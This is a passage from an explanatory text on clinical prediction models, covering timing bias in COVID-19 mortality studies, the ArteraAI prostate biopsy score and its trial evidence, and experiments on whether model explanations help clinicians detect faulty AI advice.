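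Yan and colleagues did examine earlier samples, but *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* argues that their method gave too much weight to samples taken near the outcome. Suppose 80 samples come from the last few days and the rule is right about 76 of them, while 20 come from more than a week earlier and it is right about 14. Its accuracy over all 100 samples is 90%, but only 70% for the early ones. In the Wuhan data, the rule's F1 score fell from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days. (The F1 score combines the share of actual deaths that a rule catches with the share of its death predictions that are correct.)

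Early blood tests, not just late ones, can predict death from COVID-19 well. *An Early Warning Tool for Predicting Mortality Risk of COVID-19 Patients* reports an AUC of 0.97 for a model of five predictors measured at admission. But how well a test predicts death may change during an illness, so a threshold chosen for one day may not suit another. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor* found that LDH on day 8 predicted death better than any other laboratory value in a Japanese registry.

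Ferreira attributes part of the problem to Yan and colleagues' decision to classify patients only as dead or alive, which treats a death the next day the same as a death three weeks later. Ferreira reanalysed the Wuhan data with time-to-event methods, which account for how long each patient was followed and when each death occurred. Researchers using these methods still have to measure time from a moment when a doctor would use the prediction.

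The pneumonia researchers had met the same problem. The 1997 study was meant to guide admission decisions, but its inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, some of which an emergency doctor would not yet have had. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients, used the first vital signs and laboratory results available after the patient arrived. It also included people treated at home, which the earlier data did not.

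The 2005 paper shows a legitimate way to use information that becomes available only after admission. Length of stay and later complications are good indicators of how ill a patient was, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict them alongside death and other serious outcomes. This can help the network form a better internal measure of risk. Because length of stay and complications are extra outputs rather than inputs, the network needs only the measurements from admission when a doctor uses it.

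### What to ask about treatment and timing

Anyone reviewing an extracted rule should ask which patients received treatment and whether the rule would change who receives it. Both questions apply to scans and heart tracings as well as to tables of measurements. Statins, for example, may have hidden the link between cholesterol and heart disease in the Stanford study of CT scans and laboratory tests.

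The reviewer should also check when each measurement was taken, counting forward from the decision rather than backward from the outcome. Researchers can then report accuracy separately for each day on which a doctor might use the rule.

A third question is what the clinician already knew at that moment. A blood test that predicts death a day ahead adds little if the patient is already on a ventilator with failing organs. Comparing the rule's predictions with doctors' own forecasts, made at the same time from the same information, would show whether the rule adds anything.

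Current guidance covers much of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, includes how and when researchers measured each predictor and assessed the outcome, and, where relevant, what treatments patients received. PROBAST, a companion tool for judging the risk of bias, includes a question on whether every predictor would be available when doctors are meant to use the model. A version of PROBAST updated for AI appeared in 2025.

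TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so a study can follow it and still be poorly designed. A paper that reports using each patient's last blood sample meets the requirement on timing, but readers still have to notice that no doctor could have known, when the sample was taken, that it would be the last.

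## A prostate cancer score used without a stated pattern

Doctors can use a clinical model without extracting a finding from it. The model's output then serves as the biomarker, and researchers test it directly in patients. The ArteraAI Prostate Test, sold by the company Artera, works this way. It combines images of a man's prostate biopsy with a few clinical facts and produces several scores. One score is meant to show whether he would benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. Nobody has stated which pattern in the tissue this score depends on.

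Hormone therapy here means drugs that suppress testosterone, which most prostate cancers need to grow. Adding it to radiotherapy makes the cancer less likely to spread, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, muscle loss and osteoporosis, and it may harm the heart. Most men whose cancer is confined to the prostate never develop distant metastases after radiotherapy alone, so many who take the drugs gain nothing from them.

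### How the score is made

Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built the score in two stages from stored biopsy slides of men in North American trials. First, a network learned to represent the appearance of tissue from more than 2.5 million small patches, without any data on diagnoses or outcomes. A second model then combined these image features with clinical data, including the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tissue looks. It learned to estimate how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk of distant metastasis. The researchers set the cut-off so that the top-scoring third of men in the development data counted as positive.

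The second stage used data from 2,024 men in two trials. Every man in one trial received hormone therapy, and nobody in the other did. Both trials were randomised, but one compared lengths of hormone therapy and the other compared doses of radiation. The model could therefore have learned a difference between the trials instead of an effect of the drugs, much as a network can learn to detect a hospital's scanner instead of a disease. Only a test in which men were randomly assigned to receive hormone therapy or not could rule this out.

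### The test in 1,594 men

Spratt and colleagues had set such a trial aside. RTOG 9408 had randomised men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy, and slides were available for 1,594 of them. The median follow-up was 14.9 years. The researchers locked the model before testing it on this trial and gave it to two biostatisticians. The paper describes both as independent but lists them as working for Artera.

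| Group | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Score-negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |
| Everyone | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |

By these figures, doctors would have to treat about 10 score-positive men to prevent one metastasis within 15 years, compared with about 200 score-negative men.

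A significant result in only the first group is weak evidence that the drugs work there and not in the second. Even if the drugs work equally well in both, one group can miss significance because it is smaller or by chance, and the interval for score-negative men includes 0.64, the hazard ratio for the whole trial. The researchers needed to test whether the two groups' hazard ratios differ.

### Treatment interaction

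This is the purpose of an interaction test. It adds a term to the regression for the combination of treatment and marker:

$$\log h(t) = \log h_0(t) + \beta_T T + \beta_M M + \beta_{TM}\,(T \times M)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the rate at which men develop metastases at time $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is that rate in score-negative men who had radiotherapy alone. $T$ is 1 for men who received hormone therapy, and $M$ is 1 for score-positive men. The marker is prognostic if $\beta_M$ differs from zero, because it then separates men with different risks under the same treatment. It is predictive if $\beta_{TM}$ differs from zero. (Spratt and colleagues used a version of this regression that allows for men who die of something else first.)

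The published hazard ratios are enough to fill in the whole model. The table gives rates relative to score-negative men who had radiotherapy alone, whose rate is set to 1.

| | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Score-negative | 1 | 0.92 |
| Score-positive | 1.93 | 0.66 |

Without an interaction, hormone therapy would multiply the rate by 0.92 in both rows, and score-positive men who received it would have a rate of 1.93 × 0.92, or 1.78. Their actual rate is 0.66, which is 0.37 times that. This factor, $e^{\beta_{TM}}$, is the ratio of the two hazard ratios in the trial. The published intervals imply that its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.18 to 0.78, and the published p-value is 0.01. The benefit therefore probably differs between the groups, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

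The study of defibrillators and ECGs used a similar term, but doctors had chosen who got a defibrillator, and the ECG score has not yet been tested in its own trial. In RTOG 9408, men were assigned to treatment at random, so those who received hormone therapy should have been about as ill as those who did not.

The result is weaker for survival. Score-positive men who received hormone therapy died of prostate cancer less often than those who did not (2.6% against 12.7% within 15 years), but the interaction for death from any cause was not significant (p = 0.23). Spratt and colleagues point out that 78% of the deaths in the trial were from other causes, which would hide an effect on cancer deaths. That is reasonable, but the trial still does not show that men live longer if doctors follow the score.

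### Why a prognostic marker is not enough

Many doctors already use a man's risk group to decide on hormone therapy. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A marker divides men into high-risk and low-risk groups, and there are three drugs they might take alongside radiotherapy. The figures are the shares of men who develop metastases.

| Treatment | High-risk men | Low-risk men |
|---|---|---|
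| Radiotherapy alone | 20% | 5% |
| With drug A | 10% | 2.5% |
| With drug B | 10% | 5% |
| With drug C | 20% | 2.5% |

A study of men who had only radiotherapy would produce the first row and show that the marker is strongly prognostic. A doctor who knew only that row might give all three drugs to high-risk men and none to low-risk men, which for drug C would be the opposite of the right choice.

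Drug A halves the risk in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale and the marker is not predictive in the usual sense. But the drug prevents metastasis in 10 of every 100 high-risk men and only 2.5 of every 100 low-risk men. If it has serious side effects, it may be worth taking only for high-risk men. A prognostic marker can therefore help with a treatment decision, but only if a trial has separately shown how well the drug works in each group.

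### Abiraterone in the STAMPEDE trials

Artera's older, prognostic score may also be predictive. Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, applied it to 1,137 men from two trials on the British STAMPEDE platform. The men had very high-risk cancer that had not spread to distant sites. All received long-term hormone therapy, and the trials randomly assigned some to receive abiraterone as well, a stronger drug that blocks the production of male hormones.

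Among the 268 men with the highest scores, 81% of those on abiraterone were alive without metastases after five years, compared with 62% of the others (hazard ratio 0.47). Among the remaining 869, the figures were 84% and 82% (hazard ratio 0.83). The difference in the drug's effect between the two groups was statistically significant (interaction p = 0.02).

This evidence is weaker than a test planned before the trial began, because the researchers ran the analysis afterwards. The cut-off, the 75th percentile of scores, is also in some doubt. Parker and colleagues call it previously established, but UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025), a conference report on an earlier version of the analysis, calls it "data-driven". If anyone chose the cut-off after seeing how these men had fared, the p-value is too low.

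Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a third score to predict which men benefit from long-term instead of short-term hormone therapy. In a trial that compared 28 months with 4, men with a positive score did better on the longer course, while the others showed no clear benefit from it, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026). Each of these scores needs its own evidence, because a man who would benefit from four months of hormone therapy might gain nothing from abiraterone.

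### What regulators ask of a biomarker

Regulators start from the context of use, a statement of what a biomarker is for, in which patients and for which decision. The other requirements depend on it. Analytical validity means the test measures the same thing reliably, for example when two laboratories scan the same slide. Clinical validity means the result corresponds to the disease, outcome or treatment benefit. Clinical utility means patients are better off when doctors use the test.

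On 31 July 2025, the FDA authorised a version called ArteraAI Prostate (FDA, 2025). The software estimates the 10-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer in men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread, and doctors must consider its estimates alongside other clinical information. The authorisation does not cover predicting who benefits from hormone therapy. Unlike the version Spratt and colleagues tested, this one takes only slide images as input.

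The FDA's decision summary gives the evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence for ArteraAI Prostate |
|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Three laboratories each scanned 52 samples five times. The raw score for a sample typically varied by 0.3% to 6.1% of its average. |
| Clinical validity | In 886 men at three US sites, the 10-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category, 6.6% in the intermediate one and 3.3% in the low one. |
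| Clinical utility | No trial. The FDA judged that better risk estimates would probably help doctors avoid too much or too little treatment. |

The validation included only 72 African American men, too few for a precise estimate of their risk. In the low-risk category, their estimated risk was 9.0% (interval 1.3% to 26.3%), against 2.9% for other men. The FDA also set an easy standard by asking whether the high and low categories differed from the average patient. A doctor would want to know whether the software adds anything to the Gleason score and the other facts already in the patient's file.

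The score for hormone therapy reaches patients by another route, as part of a wider test. Medical Device Network reports that Artera sells this as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and runs. Such tests generally reach the US market without FDA review.

Guideline bodies have been quicker to accept the test. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres whose guidelines many American doctors follow, added it in March 2024, according to Urology Times (2024), and UroToday reports that it is also in the 2026 edition. But the American Urological Association's 2026 guideline still bases hormone therapy on the clinical risk group. For men with unfavourable intermediate-risk or high-risk cancer who are likely to live more than ten years, it recommends offering either surgery, or radiotherapy with hormone therapy. Many score-negative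 men are in these risk groups.

In May 2026 the FDA also cleared a breast cancer test from Artera, under the device category it had created for the prostate software.

### A liver biopsy tool that pathologists can check

AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, shows how much the context of use can matter. It scores liver biopsies for MASH, an inflammatory disease caused by fat in the liver. The European Medicines Agency qualified it in March 2025 and the FDA in December 2025, both for use in clinical trials of new drugs, not for diagnosing patients. Drug developers need these scores to decide who can join a trial and whether a drug has worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

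AIM-NASH grades features of liver biopsies that pathologists already grade, including fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. A pathologist looks at the same slide and accepts or rejects the result. This makes AIM-NASH easier to supervise than Artera's test, even though both rely on deep networks. Nobody can tell by looking at a prostate biopsy whether the man would benefit from hormone therapy, so a pathologist cannot check Artera's result in the same way.

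### Does the test change treatment?

A trial called ASTuTE is studying how men and their doctors in Australia use the test. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial's first 200 men, all with intermediate-risk cancer. Each man and his doctor made a joint decision about hormone therapy, then saw the test result and decided again.

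The decision about hormone therapy changed for 55 of the 200 men (27.5%). Of the 74 who had planned to have it, 52 dropped it, and three of the other 126 added it.

The test gave 30 men a positive score, but 17 of them did not receive hormone therapy. The test report also includes a prognostic score for each man's overall risk of metastasis, and the median 10-year risk among those 17 men was 2.5%. If hormone therapy cuts that risk by two-thirds, as it did for score-positive men in RTOG 9408, it prevents a metastasis in fewer than 2 of every 100 such men. Many people would reasonably refuse months of side effects for that benefit, so a sensible decision needs both the predictive score and the prognostic one.

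ASTuTE has no control group, and some men might have changed their minds after a second conversation even without a test result. Artera is also a partner in the research. The trial has no results yet on metastases or quality of life, so it shows that decisions changed after the test but not that the new decisions are better. A US registry meant to measure the test's clinical utility enrolled its first patient in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026).

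*Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* estimates that using the score instead of the NCCN risk groups would save $12,296 per patient and add 0.01 years of life in full health, or about four days. These estimates use data from RTOG 9408, so they cannot confirm that trial's result. Randomised trials are already adjusting treatment based on a competing test, which measures the activity of 22 genes. UroToday reports that the two tests agree only moderately, so some men would get conflicting advice.

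### Is tested accuracy enough?

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, defends the use of unexplained models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. Theories about how treatments work have often been incomplete or wrong. London concludes that doctors should not prefer an explainable model to a more accurate one, and that regulators should instead limit each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

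The argument fits Artera's test well. The evidence from RTOG 9408 depends on randomisation and would be no stronger if somebody could name the pattern behind the score. Pathologists can precisely describe the pattern of tumour cells next to fat in colon cancer, but no randomised trial has shown whether patients with that pattern benefit more from chemotherapy.

A model does have to be accurate at the task it will be used for. The asthma rule came from a model that predicted pneumonia deaths well, but using it to decide who could stay at home would have been dangerous. London's position still holds in this case if "tested" means tested for the decision doctors will make.

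Changing conditions pose a harder problem for the comparison with drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a score can depend on the scanner and on how the laboratory stains the tissue. The FDA authorised Artera's software for one model of scanner and requires a check before the company adds another. The RTOG 9408 trial is also old, and Wegener and colleagues note that hormone therapy may add less benefit at today's higher radiation doses.

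The Australian results may already show such a change. In ASTuTE, 15% of the men had a positive score, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408. Almost all the Australian men had a Gleason score of 7, but that explains little of the gap, because the published percentages imply that about 29% of the men with that Gleason score in RTOG 9408 were positive. The rest could reflect other differences between the patients, or differences in how laboratories prepared and scanned the slides. If the score depended on a known type of cell, pathologists could count those cells in both groups to find out why the results differ. From the score alone, nobody can tell whether fewer men now benefit from hormone therapy or the cut-off has stopped working.

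Doctors also cannot check an individual result. According to the FDA's summary, one of 15 men with more than one slide of the highest grade had slides that fell into different risk categories. The instructions are to report the highest risk category, which is cautious, but a pathologist cannot tell which slide's result is more accurate.

Other researchers learn very little from a bare score. Without a stated pattern, they cannot look for it in another cancer, ask what causes it or design a drug against it. This matters more for science than for a man deciding about hormone therapy, who can benefit from a well-tested score without understanding it. A second randomised trial with modern radiotherapy would help him more than an explanation. An explanation would be most useful for deciding where the score is likely to fail, and so what to test next.

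### What the score responds to

Two teams have tried to find out what Artera's models detect. *Investigating the Biological Basis of Multimodal AI Predictions in Prostate Cancer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Artera partly funded, compared the model's 128 image features with maps of proteins in tissue from 170 men. One feature was stronger where there was more Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Another had correlations of about 0.8 with the androgen receptor, with PSMA (a protein common on prostate cancer cells) and with CD20, which marks a type of immune cell.

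Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses both cancer cells and immune cells, but it is odd for one feature to follow such different cells so closely. The feature may just respond to how densely cells of any kind fill the patch, since a crowded patch contains more of most proteins.

Shetty, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied men whose cancer had spread to a few sites. Higher scores were associated with extra copies of *MYC*, a gene that drives cell growth, and with more activity in genes for cell division and DNA repair. They were also associated with more fibroblasts, which produce connective tissue, and fewer immune cells of two kinds. The genetic data came from 181 men and the gene activity data from 107. The team also mapped gene activity across six slides, which came from four patients, according to UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026).

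Shetty and colleagues conclude that the model detects "real tumor biology rather than spurious signals". The correlations make it unlikely that the score is purely an artefact, but any score that identifies aggressive cancer would show similar correlations, even one that had only learned to reproduce the Gleason grade. The abstract reports no adjustment for grade. A more direct test would alter one feature at a time and measure how the score changes, as researchers did with the hobnail cells in lung cancer.

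Both studies also concern how aggressive the cancer is, whereas the score that Spratt and colleagues tested estimates the benefit of hormone therapy. Neither study examines what in the tissue makes that score positive.

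## What clinicians do with model explanations

A doctor who receives only a score, as users of Artera's prostate test do, cannot see why it might be wrong. Many developers therefore add an explanation, such as a heat map for an image or a list of influential measurements for a patient record. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged this so that clinicians can review a model's reasoning. The approach works only if clinicians notice when the reasoning is bad, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

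### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large experiment of this kind in *JAMA*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, participants saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

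Participants first assessed two patients without a model and then six with one, as Miliard explains in *JAMA research*. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from models that the researchers had trained to be biased for the other three. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

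AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct assessments:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without any model, participants were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every nine assessments. Heat maps reduced the loss by 2.2 points, only about a fifth, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

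*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites this study while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, but reports only the 9.1-point fall among participants who saw heat maps. The fall was larger among participants who saw none, so the harm came from the biased predictions, not the explanations.

The participants were young, with a median age of 34, and they answered a web survey. Unlike survey participants, clinicians on a hospital ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but they also have less time.

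### Why the heat maps did not help

Like other saliency maps, these heat maps showed which parts of the image influenced the model's output, not whether the model had a sound basis for using them. In the Michigan study, however, the location alone should have raised suspicion, because the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

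One likely reason they did not is that two-thirds of them did not know a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't know that a model can detect old age instead of pneumonia has little reason to treat a highlighted bone as a warning, and may even think the model has noticed something doctors miss. This is especially a problem for new findings, because an explanation can highlight an unexpected part of the image whether the model has made a discovery or used a shortcut.

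Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heat maps located abnormalities on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. A poorly placed heat map can therefore accompany a correct prediction, so doctors cannot simply distrust every odd heat map.

Another likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In an editorial on the Michigan study, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably worsen the effects of this bias. Scepticism may not prevent it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes research by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi in which experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI system, but were influenced by it as much as novices who trusted it more.

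### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

A heat map might work better if it came with words doctors already use. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built a model that does this for pigmented skin lesions (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). They trained it on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The model labels the signs it detects, outlines them on the image and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs.

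The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first on their own, then with the model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with wrong predictions | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

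The model's predictions improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.34). The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%. Clinicians may also have accepted more wrong predictions when they saw explanations, though that increase could be due to chance.

A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a benefit from explanations. It used a more accurate model and showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident, because the longer lists in the first study might have confused people. Among 76 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain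 was less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

All the dermatologists saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a group that saw the images twice without explanations would have been a better safeguard.

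The team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations on the screen, they looked at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. Doctors seem to look more closely when they disagree with the model, and this extra scrutiny gives little protection against a wrong prediction that they find plausible.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

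Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Twenty-four of them worked without a model, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

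| Format of advice | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

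(The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, 7.2 points more than a diagnosis alone. GPT-4 got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, but the advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not significant when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though they point out that this comparison excludes cases where advice could have made the most difference.

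Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The table supports this only when radiologists who saw the reasoning are compared with those who saw a list of five diagnoses. They followed wrong advice about as often as radiologists who saw just one diagnosis. These two groups also followed the advice equally often (about 90%) when the diagnosis and its explanation were both right. They differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors. Radiologists then followed the advice 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% with a diagnosis alone. Careful checking of the reasoning is unlikely to produce that result, though the cases in this comparison may differ between formats.

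The list of five may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named options stop thinking of others.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't record how it reached its answer. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) warn in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that it may only be the account that seems to fit best. A radiologist can still compare the reasoning with the scan, as they would a colleague's opinion, but this tests the argument without showing whether the model used it.

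### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Explanations can improve doctors' accuracy even if they do not help doctors tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model that chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations make doctors 5 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction. Doctors will accept four more correct predictions and one more wrong one, a net gain of three correct diagnoses. If the model is right in only 40 of 100 cases, they will accept two more correct predictions and three more wrong ones, so their accuracy will fall. An experiment with an accurate model can therefore make explanations seem to help doctors catch the model's errors when they only increase doctors' trust in it.

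In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The paper warns against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from studies in which almost every type of explanation affected how much weight clinicians gave the advice, without necessarily improving their ability to judge it.

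A doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction may not have followed it, since they might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* therefore also records how often unassisted physicians' judgments matched wrong suggestions they had not seen. Physicians who saw the suggestions agreed with them more often, which may reflect overreliance, but the difference was not significant.

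Studies disagree about who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most experienced at examining skin lesions gained the most, while the 2025 study found no link between benefit and years of practice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most. It also mentions that over-reliance might be reduced by designing software that makes users stop and think before accepting a suggestion.

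### Can an explanation justify one decision?

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a model's decision about an individual patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before replying to it. The argument is that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many patients, but in a single case users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense, so they rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may be responding to something else in that area.

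Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation instead. In a 2020 talk, Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on a different population. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model whose formula they could see than from one that gave no explanation. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the false sense of insight that after-the-fact explanations can give "ersatz understanding."

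Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a patient record, each input has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that body mass index and blood glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. This is a fair point, but knowing which inputs drove a prediction does not always explain why they did. The doctors in the pneumonia project could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but they needed outside knowledge to suspect that intensive care was responsible.

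The 2024 melanoma study uses another approach, in which the model names the sign as well as its location. This removes some of the guesswork. But the model can name only signs that dermatologists have marked in its training images, so this kind of explanation cannot convey a pattern that medicine has not described.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that users' biases are a reason to train them, not to abandon explanations. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, but few conclude that science should give up significance tests. Training might well have helped the Michigan participants, and an experiment could test this by teaching half the participants about shortcuts first. Until there is evidence that training works, relying on a heat map to protect patients from a faulty model would be unwise.

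Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They note that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data without any explanation of the model's output. That comparison would give doctors some of what Ghassemi asks for.

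Both sides accept that explanations help people who audit models. Auditors can examine hundreds of cases, test their suspicions on new data and spend weeks on the work. Researchers who extract new findings from models work under similar conditions.

### From a prediction to a finding

Other researchers can test a new finding before any doctor uses it, and doctors can learn it in advance, whereas they have to judge an unfamiliar explanation of a prediction during a consultation. Ophthalmologists learned to recognise some sex differences in the retina in about 15 minutes, and pathologists learned to score tumour cells next to fat. A feature that no one can name, such as I87 in the Stanford CT scans, cannot be taught this way.

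New findings are also at a disadvantage because doctors tend to trust explanations that match what they already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed cardiovascular staff charts of how much each measurement had contributed to a prediction. Many participants liked the charts partly because they fitted their clinical experience. "That matches what I would have guessed," said one clinician about the top-ranked blood test. Doctors have no such reason to trust a finding that is new to medicine, so they have to judge it by how well researchers have tested it.

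Unfamiliar terms are another obstacle. The charts used SHAP values, which show how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, and one clinician did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for normal ranges to see whether a patient's result was unusual. Most participants understood the charts after a short explanation, but a busy doctor might not get one.

Even doctors may use different words for the same pattern. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a model feature that responds to chest pain, troponin (a protein released by damaged heart muscle) and part of the heart tracing. One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. A new finding therefore needs a definition with example images or a formula, as well as a name.

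### Turning an odds ratio into people per 1,000

Researchers often report a finding's strength as an odds ratio, which doesn't tell a doctor how many patients are affected. Suppose a scan feature has an odds ratio of 1.3 for a disease that 2% of people without the feature develop within five years. To find the risk for people with the feature, convert the 2% to odds, multiply by 1.3 and convert back:

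$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} = 0.0204 \qquad 0.0204 \times 1.3 = 0.0265 \qquad \frac{0.0265}{1 + 0.0265} = 0.0258$$

Over five years, about 26 of every 1,000 people with the feature develop the disease, compared with 20 of every 1,000 without it. The feature is therefore associated with about 6 extra cases per 1,000 people, and about 974 of every 1,000 people with it stay free of the disease.

The baseline risk makes a large difference. If 20% of people without the feature developed the disease, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 200 to about 245 cases per 1,000 people. "30% higher odds" describes both situations, but a doctor might order a follow-up scan only in the second.

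The confidence interval should be converted the same way. With a 2% baseline, an interval from 1.1 to 1.5 becomes roughly 22 to 30 cases per 1,000, or 2 to 10 more than the baseline.

Some published odds ratios are harder to convert. If researchers adjusted the odds ratio for age and other factors, the conversion is only approximate for a mixed group of patients. In the Stanford study of CT scans, the odds ratios compare people whose feature strength differs by one standard deviation, not groups with and without the feature. The researchers would have to choose a cut-off and count the outcomes on each side of it.

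### Action, uncertainty and time

A doctor who knows a patient's risk still needs to know what to do about it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask about a clinical AI tool, starting with which decision it changes. "Predicts deterioration" is too vague an answer because it doesn't specify whether the doctor should reassess the patient, order a test or arrange a transfer. A finding from a model should also be tied to a specific decision. If no study supports any action, whoever reports the finding should advise doctors to change nothing yet. Otherwise, some may order tests or treatments that nobody has shown to help.

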